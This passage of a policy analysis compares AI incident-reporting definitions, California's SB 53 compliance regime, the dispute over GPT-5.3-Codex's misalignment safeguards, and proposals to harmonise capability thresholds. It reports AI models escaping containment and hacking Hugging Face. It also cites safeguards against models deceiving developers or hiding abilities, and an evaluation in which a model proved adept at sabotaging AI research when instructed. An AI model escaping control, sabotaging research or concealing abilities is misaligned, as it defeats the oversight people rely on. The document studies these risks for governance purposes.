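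| Rule | Hugging Face break-in | Meta's near miss | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's definition, also used by New York and Illinois | Arguable, under the deception rule only | No, unless the model deceived Meta in a way that showed greater catastrophic risk | No, until it results in death or injury |
| New York, early RAISE bill | Probably, because the models acted on their own and controls failed | Probably, if it was evidence of increased risk | Probably, if it was evidence of increased risk |
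| EU AI Act | Disputed | Probably not, because there was no serious harm | Unclear, because copying may not count as serious harm to property |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, within five days | Probably not, and Meta has not signed | Yes, within five days |
| OECD | Incident, according to its monitor | Hazard by the definition, but the monitor calls it an incident | Probably a hazard |

The table applies each definition as if it had been in force and covered the developer. In July 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

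The rules differ most on the theft. A company that signed the Code would have five days to tell the AI Office that a dangerous model had been stolen, but might never have to file an incident report in California. The Code's approach is better here because the developer cannot take a stolen model back, and waiting for an injury would delay the warning past the point when it is most useful.

The OECD's monitor seems to apply its own distinction loosely. It generates its labels with AI and warns that they do not represent the organisation's official views. It called Meta's event an incident because an attack was a "realized harm scenario", even though the same entry says that no damage occurred. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) cites disruption of critical infrastructure as the reason for calling the Hugging Face event an incident. That is a broad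 use of the term for a site that shares AI models, and a power company would probably use it more narrowly.

### Counting incidents

These differences make incident statistics very hard to compare. Suppose that in one year developers have 40 near misses, five thefts of weights without injury and one loss of control that injures someone. They might file one report under California's definition and as many as 46 under New York's original rule, but the lower count wouldn't mean that California was safer. If New York had applied its original rule and then switched to California's, its count would have fallen sharply without any improvement in safety.

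Databases also differ on what counts as one incident. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers the intrusions at all three organisations in one entry. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, lists Anthropic's evaluation incidents separately but has one entry for the whole Hugging Face affair, in which Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. Someone who ranked the companies by number of entries could therefore conclude that Anthropic fared worse that summer, even though the difference in entries came from how the database divided the events.

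No state has published an official count of incidents yet, and the AI Office does not seem to have published one either. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report on critical safety incidents as due on 1 January 2027. New York's reports begin in 2028 and Illinois's by 2029. If California's first report contains no incidents, that won't show that developers kept their models under control in 2026, because most of the known escapes injured nobody.

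Even the three states' figures will be difficult to add together, although their definitions match, because each state will publish anonymised totals and the same incident may have to be reported in all three. If each state's total is four, the true number of incidents could be anywhere from four to twelve. The states could identify duplicates by giving each incident a shared reference number, but none of their laws requires one.

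*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats the sorting of incident information as a choice California still has to make. It also says the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Better sorting would help with the reports California receives, but not with near misses that companies never report.

Incident reports are moving somewhat towards a common form. In their reporting systems, all three states must ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The OECD also proposed a common reporting framework in 2025 that governments can adopt voluntarily.

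The state laws could eventually let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead, if it is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report. Illinois would accept the federal standard only if it also included independent audits, so a single federal form might satisfy California and New York but leave companies filing separately in Illinois.

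## Compliance: what the law does with words that companies define

California, New York and Illinois make a company's safety framework legally binding but leave most of the wording to the company. The EU's Code of Practice specifies more of what a framework must contain, and a regulator judges the result. This difference matters most when a company seems to have broken one of its own rules. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by not following its own framework, and much of the argument was about where one phrase appeared in a table.

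### How SB 53 works

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must write a "frontier AI framework", publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the mitigations it applies, its use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights. The company must describe how it "approaches" each subject. As the Carnegie Endowment explained shortly after the law passed, SB 53 specifies no standards or methods for the framework, but a company must follow the methods it sets out.

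When the company deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It can put these in a system card, so companies that already published system cards did not need a new kind of document.

Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about their compliance with their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, but this exemption does not cover the duty to follow the framework. A company that honestly misread its own policy might therefore avoid a penalty for saying it had complied but still face one for failing to comply.

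A company can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Only California's Attorney General can sue over violations of these duties. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold that counts as large. It is trivial for the biggest developers, so bad publicity would probably hurt them more than the fine.

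Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. One California State Assembly committee analysis describes a draft that required annual third-party audits of whether developers had followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have begun in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. A later Assembly analysis lists amendments that added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. According to CSIS, legislators added the audit requirement in July 2025 and removed it before final passage.

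### The advantage of being vague

Suppose one company promises in its framework that two independent teams will each test every new model for at least 14 days. A second company's framework commits it to outside testing "where appropriate". One of the first company's teams drops out after nine days, and the company releases its model anyway. The second company has a single team test its model for three days. Only the first company has broken the law, even though its model had 23 days of outside testing, compared with three for the second company's.

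SB 53 doesn't reward companies for being precise. Every number, deadline or named test in a framework gives a company another way to violate the law, while a promise to take "appropriate" steps is very hard to break.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law would let a company write, in effect, that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. This seems overstated. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a company that fails to publish a compliant document. A framework with no protocols would therefore be legally risky. But a company could probably satisfy the law with a few pages of soft commitments on the ten subjects a framework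 must cover. The law requires companies to address each subject, but does much less to make them say anything definite about it.

ARI also objected that a company can drop a commitment by publishing an updated policy. That is true, but the company must publish its reasons, and the new wording would not excuse an earlier violation.

The law requires a company to describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. In some industries, a clause like this would bring in hundreds of pages of detailed requirements. For frontier AI there is much less to bring in, because ISO and NIST have not set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law also requires only a description of the company's approach to standards, so OpenAI's statement that its framework is "informed by" ISO 42001 and the NIST framework may well be enough.

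The legislature seems to have wanted more standardization than the law requires. In its findings, it declared a need for "standardized, and objective reporting" by frontier developers. The law makes reporting mandatory, but two companies can still report on different thresholds, using different tests.

A better defence is that publicity discourages vagueness. Frameworks are public, so researchers can compare them, and customers and journalists can criticise the weak ones. Lawfare, a legal publication, notes that SB 53 forces transparency on developers that had not followed best practice, and gives xAI as an example. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Anthropic's experience with fixed tests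 supports this. If California had written the tests of 2024 into law, companies would still have to run them even though the results would mean very little.

But publicity also makes it risky for a company to be precise. Critics can give a vague framework a low score, as SaferAI did with several, but they can't easily accuse the company of violating it. They can check whether a company kept a specific promise, and a broken promise attracts much more press coverage than a weak one.

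### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out.

Within days, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The complaint was not about the separate safeguards OpenAI had introduced against misuse by hackers.

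The disputed rule is in the row for High cybersecurity models in OpenAI's table of thresholds. The relevant parts are in separate columns.

| Column | Relevant wording |
|---|---|
| Associated risk of severe harm | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could bypass OpenAI's technical controls could compromise its ability to manage all other risks |
| Risk-specific safeguard guidelines | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment |

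The Midas Project said that a High rating for cybersecurity is enough to trigger the safeguards. OpenAI said that the model must also have long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. The company admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

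The wording is more ambiguous than Calvin suggests. The safeguards column contains no condition about autonomy, which supports the Midas Project's reading. But its heading describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", so a reader could reasonably match each safeguard to a risk in the column beside it. The misalignment safeguards would then go with the risk that mentions autonomy.

A second table in the framework is ambiguous on this point. In its row for long-range autonomy, the "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. That wording covers every High model, but its place in the long-range autonomy row could limit it to those that also have that ability.

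The rule also refers to large-scale internal deployment, so whether OpenAI broke it would depend on how widely the company's staff were using the model. The public release alone would not prove a violation.

OpenAI's position has a more serious problem, even if its reading of the rule is correct. The company defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise a "High" threat such as a cyberattack. In the system card, it said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate cyber operations from start to finish. A model that might be able to do that might also have the autonomy a cyberattack requires.

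GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI took this as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". However, the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, an outside security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy on proxy tests, and that internal experts agreed. But the company also said it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

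OpenAI therefore applied two standards of proof to the same model. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because tests had not shown that the model had it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about both, it would have needed the misalignment safeguards even under its own reading.

Tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, also gave some reason to want those safeguards. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better at sabotaging AI research than human experts or any model it had tested before. The model rarely acted deceptively, and Apollo had explicitly told it to commit the sabotage, so the result does not show that it would do so unprompted. But Apollo warned that the improvement may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to cause harm.

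The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny possible investigations. The Midas Project cannot bring the case itself, so no court will decide between the two readings unless the Attorney General sues.

A court would also have little guidance on how to read an ambiguous framework. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no equivalent rule. Adding one would be a fairly simple way to make vagueness less advantageous, since a company would bear the risk of its own unclear wording. Such a rule would not help much with words like "appropriate", which are clear enough but leave the decision to the company.

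OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by changing the rule before the release and publishing a justification. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. That is fair, but the dispute also warns other companies that specific commitments carry legal risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic had already complained that OpenAI's standards were too vague, but they were specific enough for someone to accuse the company of breaking the law. A company that had never promised misalignment safeguards could have released the same model without facing that accusation.

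### One company, two frameworks

Three months later, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and designated it the company's framework under SB 53. The document is also the public summary of the Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI maintains under the EU Code, which suggests that a fuller, private version exists for the AI Office.

OpenAI describes its new governance framework as focused on "specific regulatory obligations", so its scope differs from that of the Preparedness Framework. The governance framework covers models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on training compute, while the Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

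There are good reasons to keep companies' voluntary commitments separate from legal requirements. A model that falls below the legal thresholds could still be dangerous, and a company may hesitate to try stricter rules if each attempt could lead to a lawsuit. If every voluntary promise became enforceable, companies would probably make fewer of them.

But the separation also moves OpenAI's more precise promises out of the document it has designated as legally binding. The table compares what the two frameworks require for a model like GPT-5.3-Codex.

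| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity level | High | Tier 2, in nearly the same words |
| Safeguards tied to that level | Safeguards against misuse for release, safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use, and strong security | None in particular |
| Who handles changes | The Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework | The legal department oversees updates, and material ones go to two boards for oversight |

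The governance framework omits the rule at the centre of the February dispute. If OpenAI released a similar model today, critics could still accuse it of breaking the Preparedness Framework, but they would find it much harder to show that it had broken SB 53. OpenAI did not necessarily write the new document to avoid such accusations. Anthropic had published a separate framework for SB 53 in December 2025, before the dispute began, and a company operating in both California and Europe has an obvious use for one document that covers both.

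It is less clear that a company can decide which of its documents is binding. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits the definition because it sets out protocols for managing catastrophic risks. The Attorney General could argue that both documents count as frameworks. OpenAI could reply that the law requires "a" framework and that it has named one. OpenAI probably has the stronger argument, although its statement that the two documents "together" describe its practices lends some support to the Attorney General's.

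The Preparedness Framework can also matter indirectly, because the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. Suppose OpenAI announced that a model had passed every check in the Preparedness Framework when it knew it had skipped one. Skipping the check might not violate OpenAI's SB 53 framework, but the announcement could violate the ban.

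Anthropic's legal document covers cyberattacks, which its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy does not. California could therefore hold Anthropic to what it wrote about cyberattacks in the legal document, even though the voluntary policy would not have required any safeguards for Claude Mythos Preview.

Keeping the documents separate may also reduce how much a company has to explain. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's framework under SB 53, the company might have had to publish a justification for dropping cyber operations from the policy.

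### The EU Code and the AI Office

The EU Code of Practice makes it harder for a framework to be vague because it specifies more of what the framework must contain. A company that signs still chooses its own risk tiers, but they must be measurable, and the company must explain why it considers a given level of risk acceptable. It must also describe the safeguards it expects to need at each tier and estimate when its models will reach the next one. It then sends the framework to the AI Office, along with a report on each model.

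Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show the AI Office in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, while the maximum for a single violation in California is $1 million.

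The Code is voluntary, so the Commission can fine a company for breaching the AI Act or refusing to cooperate, but not just for departing from the Code. Following the Code is still the simplest way to show compliance with the Act, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Unlike SB 53, this arrangement gives companies a reason to make commitments.

The Code also required less new paperwork than its length suggests. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared the Code's third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies. They found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the safety and security measures. They warned that this was not a test of legal compliance, and a relevant passage may fall well short of what a measure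 requires. But the study weakens the objection that the Code's requirements have no connection to industry practice.

The Code requires tiers for each systemic risk, but OpenAI has no public tiers for harmful manipulation, so its case is a good test of how strictly the AI Office will apply the Code. The fuller version of OpenAI's framework may contain more, but if it doesn't, the AI Office will have to decide whether a company can meet the Code by explaining why it doesn't yet have a measurable tier. Accepting that explanation might be sensible, because manipulation is hard to test before release, but other companies could then use the same explanation to avoid defining a difficult threshold.

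A company can read SB 53 and know roughly what it has to publish, but it can't be sure in advance what the AI Office will judge adequate. Much of the company's exchange with the office is also private, so outsiders may learn less about a disputed threshold in Europe than they learned from the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Audits and baseline standards in the states

New York and Illinois largely copied California's approach, with some differences in enforcement. New York's maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. Illinois requires large developers to undergo annual compliance audits by independent third parties, according to KPMG (2026). CSIS reports that New York's bill also required outside evaluation until legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition.

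Audits would address one of ARI's main complaints about SB 53, that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. It has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An auditor in Illinois could learn from internal records, for example, how widely a company's staff had used a model before its safeguards were ready.

But a compliance audit can only be as demanding as the rules the auditor is checking. If a company has promised "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor can confirm little more than that someone at the company considered them appropriate. Audits might even give companies more reason to be vague, because they make it more likely that someone will notice a broken promise. They would work much better if companies also had to state, for each threshold, what evidence would show that a model had crossed it. Companies could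 still choose their tests and replace outdated ones.

ARI wanted a law to require reasonable safeguards as well, and cited New York's RAISE Act as an example. New York has since removed the ban ARI praised on releasing unreasonably risky models, so none of the three states now has a general rule that a framework must be good enough.

The case for starting with flexible rules is that governments do not yet know what counts as good enough. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules by letting companies design their own practices and requiring them to disclose the results, which government bodies can then verify.

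This is a good argument for keeping technical tests out of a statute, but a weaker one for accepting vague frameworks, because if a company promises only to act appropriately and later reports that it did, the state learns almost nothing about which safeguards work. The Carnegie report treats the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices California still has to make. SB 53 gives no agency the power to set binding rules on this, so the state would have to rely on guidance, lawsuits or a new law.

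California may pass a new law. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published eight days after the Carnegie report, the governor's office recommended state baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and deployment, and the power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. These are only recommendations, but Newsom has already signed two laws that would help carry them out. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

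A baseline would limit how far companies could reduce their duties by choosing softer words. Companies would still have a reason to avoid precise promises above the baseline, since SB 53 would continue to make those enforceable. Legislators could address this by penalising companies for falling below the baseline and requiring them only to disclose and explain any departure from their stricter promises. Companies could then set more ambitious thresholds without increasing their legal risk, and the public would still learn of any they missed.

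## Common minimum thresholds: can the companies' wordings become one test?

A state baseline like the one California is considering would need tests that work for every company. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola and colleagues tried to build such tests from the wordings that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use. They define harmonisation as a common minimum requirement and a common way to measure it, with each company free to be stricter. They propose minimums for cyberattacks and AI research, but conclude that nobody can set one for biological weapons yet. They present the result as a method rather than a finished set of numbers.

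### Expected harm as a common unit

OpenAI's cyber threshold describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes additional expected harm. To compare them, the paper converts capabilities into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, the formula is:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

The paper calculates expected harm with and without the model, subtracts the second from the first, and adds up the differences for all types of attack. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 break-ins a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $100 million. If a model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 15%, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million.

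The added harm also depends on who can use the model. The authors therefore multiply it by an exposure figure, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public API (an online service that passes requests to the model). The figure is 2 if the company publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. For restricted access, they calculate it from five parts:

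exposure = share of attackers with access × capability left after safeguards × volume of use allowed × share of misuse that goes undetected + leakage

Most company thresholds apply to a model before anyone decides how to release it. This formula includes the release decision in the measurement, which is probably the paper's most useful idea.

### The $68 billion estimate

For cyberattacks, the paper starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. It divides this among ten types of attack, from phishing to disruption of critical infrastructure, and assumes that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would increase attempts by 2% to 20%, depending on the type. For phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year without the model and 16 million more with it. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $10,000, the added harm is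 $19.2 billion. The added harm for all ten types is $67.9 billion.

| Release condition | Exposure | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| API for trusted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

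To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. It could do this if, for example, only 10% of attackers got access, safeguards halved the model's usefulness to them, usage limits halved their attempts, and monitoring missed 60% of the misuse. Multiplying these figures gives exactly 1.5%, so any leakage would push exposure above that level.

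OpenAI has published one measurement of this kind, which compares the public and Daybreak Blue versions of GPT-6 Astra on exploit tasks. It covers only one of the five parts and doesn't show how much the public version would help with phishing, which accounts for more of the $68 billion than any other type of attack.

Anterola and colleagues warn repeatedly that most of their inputs are their own informed guesses. They chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they have no source for the exposure figures. The $500 billion total is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. As the total increases across that range, the added harm under public access rises from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion, and the exposure target falls from about 7% to 0.7%.

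Their conclusion that public access would add more than $1 billion a year is still fairly robust. For the central estimate to fall below $1 billion, every assumed increase in attempts would have to be about 68 times smaller. Phishing, for example, would have to rise by 0.3% instead of 20%. The conclusion about trusted users is much weaker because it depends directly on the unsourced exposure figures.

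A bigger problem is that most of the total has little to do with the abilities that make Mythos Preview unusual. About $50 billion comes from phishing, common malware, email scams and ransomware attacks on small businesses. By the paper's calculation, a model that never completed AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would still add $49.9 billion, about 50 times the $1 billion limit. The dollar total therefore can't show where a threshold for advanced hacking should be.

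Mythos Preview's hacking skill accounts for another $18 billion. For attacks on large companies, the paper uses a success rate of 60%, because a version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. But that simulation has no active defenders, and multiplying the paper's own estimates for each stage of a similar attack gives 8.4%. Using that figure would reduce the $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. The paper acknowledges the discrepancy but does not resolve it.

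The estimate also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help prevented half of the harm from the common attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. Google DeepMind's threshold is about additional expected harm, so it could reasonably count this help. The paper's translation therefore omits one of the main reasons a model might reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's.

On the other hand, the estimate counts only extra attacks and assumes that existing attackers don't improve. The baseline includes 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on large companies, half of which succeed. If the model also raised the success rate of those attacks to 60%, the added harm from this type of attack would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Nobody knows which of the two omissions affects the estimate more.

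### A yearly total and a single incident

The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident. The paper instead applies it to all the harm in a year, and states that exceeding its limit does not mean exceeding the law's. The $500 billion also includes spending on cyber defence, which is not property damage.

The two tests differ enough that, by the paper's own figures, a model could be 68 times over the yearly limit and only occasionally cause an incident large enough for SB 53. Only two of the ten attack types cause at least $1 billion in damage per success on average, and under the paper's assumptions a model like Mythos Preview would add one successful attack of either type about every 380 years. It would also add an attack on a software supplier about every three years. These attacks cause $500 million in damage on average, but some could exceed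 $1 billion.

A yearly total has the advantage of counting harm spread across many small incidents, such as the thousand separate poisonings that California's definition excludes. But a legislature using it would have to choose a new number, because $1 billion in a year is a much lower threshold than $1 billion in one incident.

### A minimum for cyberattacks

Under the proposed trigger for cyberattacks, a model would reach the lowest of several levels if it fully completed the simulation The Last Ones at a rate distinguishable from zero. This trigger does not depend on the dollar estimate. Testers would use a budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed setup and a number of attempts chosen in advance. The proposal's rationale is that no model completed the simulation before 2026, so the first completion marks a real change in what models can do. Under this rule, both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview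 would have triggered stronger safeguards in April.

The proposal also includes a statistical condition, to avoid relying on "a single noisy draw". Testers would use the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a confidence interval for the success rate, and the model would reach the level only if the lower end of this interval was above zero.

This statistical condition adds no protection against one lucky run, because a model meets it whenever it succeeds at least once. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. If a model fails all ten attempts, the lower end is zero. If it succeeds once, the lower end is about 0.25%. For any number of attempts, the lower end is zero if they all fail and above zero if at least one succeeds.

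The number of attempts matters a great deal, and the paper does not specify it. A model with a 1% success rate would have about a 10% chance of reaching the level in ten attempts, but a 63% chance in 100. A company that wanted to avoid the safeguards could therefore choose to run fewer attempts.

Requiring the lower end to be above 5% would protect against luck, since a model would need three successes in ten attempts. But ten attempts would still be too few for a close case. The paper uses OpenAI's count of two completions for GPT-5.5, which gives a lower end of 2.5% and puts the model below the line. AISI later reported three, which gives 6.7% and puts it above. The paper rejects a specific percentage because someone would have to defend the choice, but a "non-zero" rule also depends on a less visible choice, the number of attempts.

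A rule that a single success is enough could still be a sensible precaution, because attackers can try many times, and even a 1% success rate is dangerous if attempts take little time or money. Testers would then need to check that the success was genuine, for example by looking for shortcuts in the simulation and repeating the test.

The proposal also leaves open which safeguards a company would have to add. One company might add a filter and release the model to everyone, while another might limit it to a few partners, and both could say they had responded to the same trigger. The companies would still not share an operational meaning, because they would agree on the test but not on what it requires them to do.

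The lowest level is also less useful now that several models have passed it. Anterola and colleagues say the higher levels matter more, which cover models that can find unknown flaws by themselves or break into hardened targets from start to finish. They suggest testing whether models can find and exploit flaws with CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The best models in their comparison succeeded about 20% of the time. They do not identify a comparable test for hardened targets.

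### Why biology has no minimum yet

The paper found the companies' lower biological thresholds hard to harmonise, even though they describe roughly the same scenario. It could not estimate any part of the expected harm formula from observed events, because sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to show how many people would attempt one, how often they would succeed or how many would die. Experts can estimate these figures, but nobody can check the estimates against a record of past attacks.

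The Last Ones also has no biological equivalent. The authors wanted a test that models had not already mastered, that several organisations had validated, and that covered the whole process from planning to release. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two conditions but covers only part of the process. Anthropic's uplift trials cover more of it, but other organisations cannot repeat them independently. A controlled exercise by RAND in 2024 found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model, but it rated whole plans rather than the chance of success at each stage.

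An attacker has to complete every stage, so the overall chance of success is the chance of completing the first stage multiplied by the chance of completing each later stage once the earlier ones are done. Language models have helped most with planning and information, while practical laboratory work and access to materials remain harder. The proposed minimum would therefore respond only to improvements at the hard stages.

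This is less consistent with the rest of their method than it seems. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success at planning from 40% to 80%, while the chance of completing everything else stays at 0.1%. The overall chance of success rises from 0.04% to 0.08%. Almost every attempt would still fail, but the expected harm doubles. A rule based on expected harm should count that increase, even if a company then decides that the remaining risk is low. The restriction makes more sense for future models, because they can't add much more at stages where help is already close to its maximum.

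The paper describes what a biological minimum could look like. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine thousands of possible values for those estimates. The threshold might apply if at least one in ten of the results showed the model doubling the chance of success. Such a threshold would specify how much doubt a company could accept, which the companies' current biological thresholds do not. A research consortium led by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, is working on the missing estimates.

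Even then, this minimum would focus on mass-casualty attacks, as the companies do, and not on the much smaller attacks that SB 53 also covers.

### Three wordings for AI research

The companies also have thresholds for models that speed up AI research. The danger is that new abilities could appear faster than people can learn to control them. The paper compares the following wordings.

| Company | Wording | Comparison period |
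|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities" | Progress expected without significant help from AI |
| OpenAI, Critical | A generational improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", kept up "sustainably for several months" | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Not specified |

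A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, takes only about four weeks. It also reaches that level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", whatever the rate of progress. OpenAI's lower level, High, covers a model as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model rated High in this category requires strong security.

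Anterola and colleagues show that Anthropic's and OpenAI's numbers can correspond to the same amount of extra progress, even though they look very different. This progress can be measured in units of one normal year's progress.

- At twice the normal rate, a year produces two units. Without the acceleration it would have produced one, so the extra progress is one unit.
- At five times the normal rate, three months produce 1.25 units. Without the acceleration they would have produced 0.25, so the extra progress is again one unit.

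The arithmetic is correct, and the authors show that it also works if capabilities grow exponentially. But the equivalence depends on several assumptions:

- "Several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's wording requires two extra years of progress.
- Anthropic's doubling has to last a year. Its wording covers a rate that the company observes or expects, so it might not have to wait that long.
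- Normal progress was the same in 2024 as over the whole period from 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic used as its baseline in earlier versions.
- The total amount of extra progress matters, and not how quickly it arrives.

The assumption about the baseline is doubtful because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. If normal progress in 2024 was 1.5 times the longer average, OpenAI's threshold would require about 1.6 years of extra progress by the older standard, compared with one year for Anthropic's. Anthropic's stricter wording of July 2026 would change the comparison again.

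The assumption about speed matters even more. Governments and safety researchers have much less time to react to an extra year of progress if it happens in three months than if it is spread over a year, so these are different dangers if the main worry is that oversight will fall behind.

The proposal sets the common minimum at five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months. It uses this version because a model needs more advanced abilities to reach it, so a company that already accepts a stricter rule should have no trouble accepting this one. But a model that doubled the rate of progress for ten years would never reach the minimum, even though it would add ten extra years of progress. Google DeepMind's wording fits the proposal mainly because "substantially" is so vague.

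### Did Claude Mythos Preview cross the line?

The paper measures the rate of progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It compares a company's newest leading model with one released at least three months earlier, divides the increase in score by the time between the releases, and compares the result with a past trend.

On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. That is 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate, the comparison uses the increase from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 16 points in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The recent rate is 2.66 times the normal rate.

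| Test | What it requires | Mythos Preview | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common minimum, based on OpenAI's wording | Five times the normal rate for three months | 2.66 times | Not reached |
| Anthropic's April wording, rate only | Twice the normal rate | 2.66 times | Reached |
| Extra progress, used to show that the two are equivalent | One extra year | About 0.6 of a year | Not reached |

The last row follows from the same figures. At the normal rate, Anthropic would have gained about 6 points in 134 days. It gained 16, and the extra 10 points equal about 0.6 of a year's normal progress. If the faster rate had continued for about 85 more days, the extra progress would have reached a full year's worth, but the ratio would have stayed at 2.66 and the model would still have been far below the common minimum.

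The verdict therefore depends on which wording a company chooses, even though the paper treats the wordings as equivalent. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach the common minimum.

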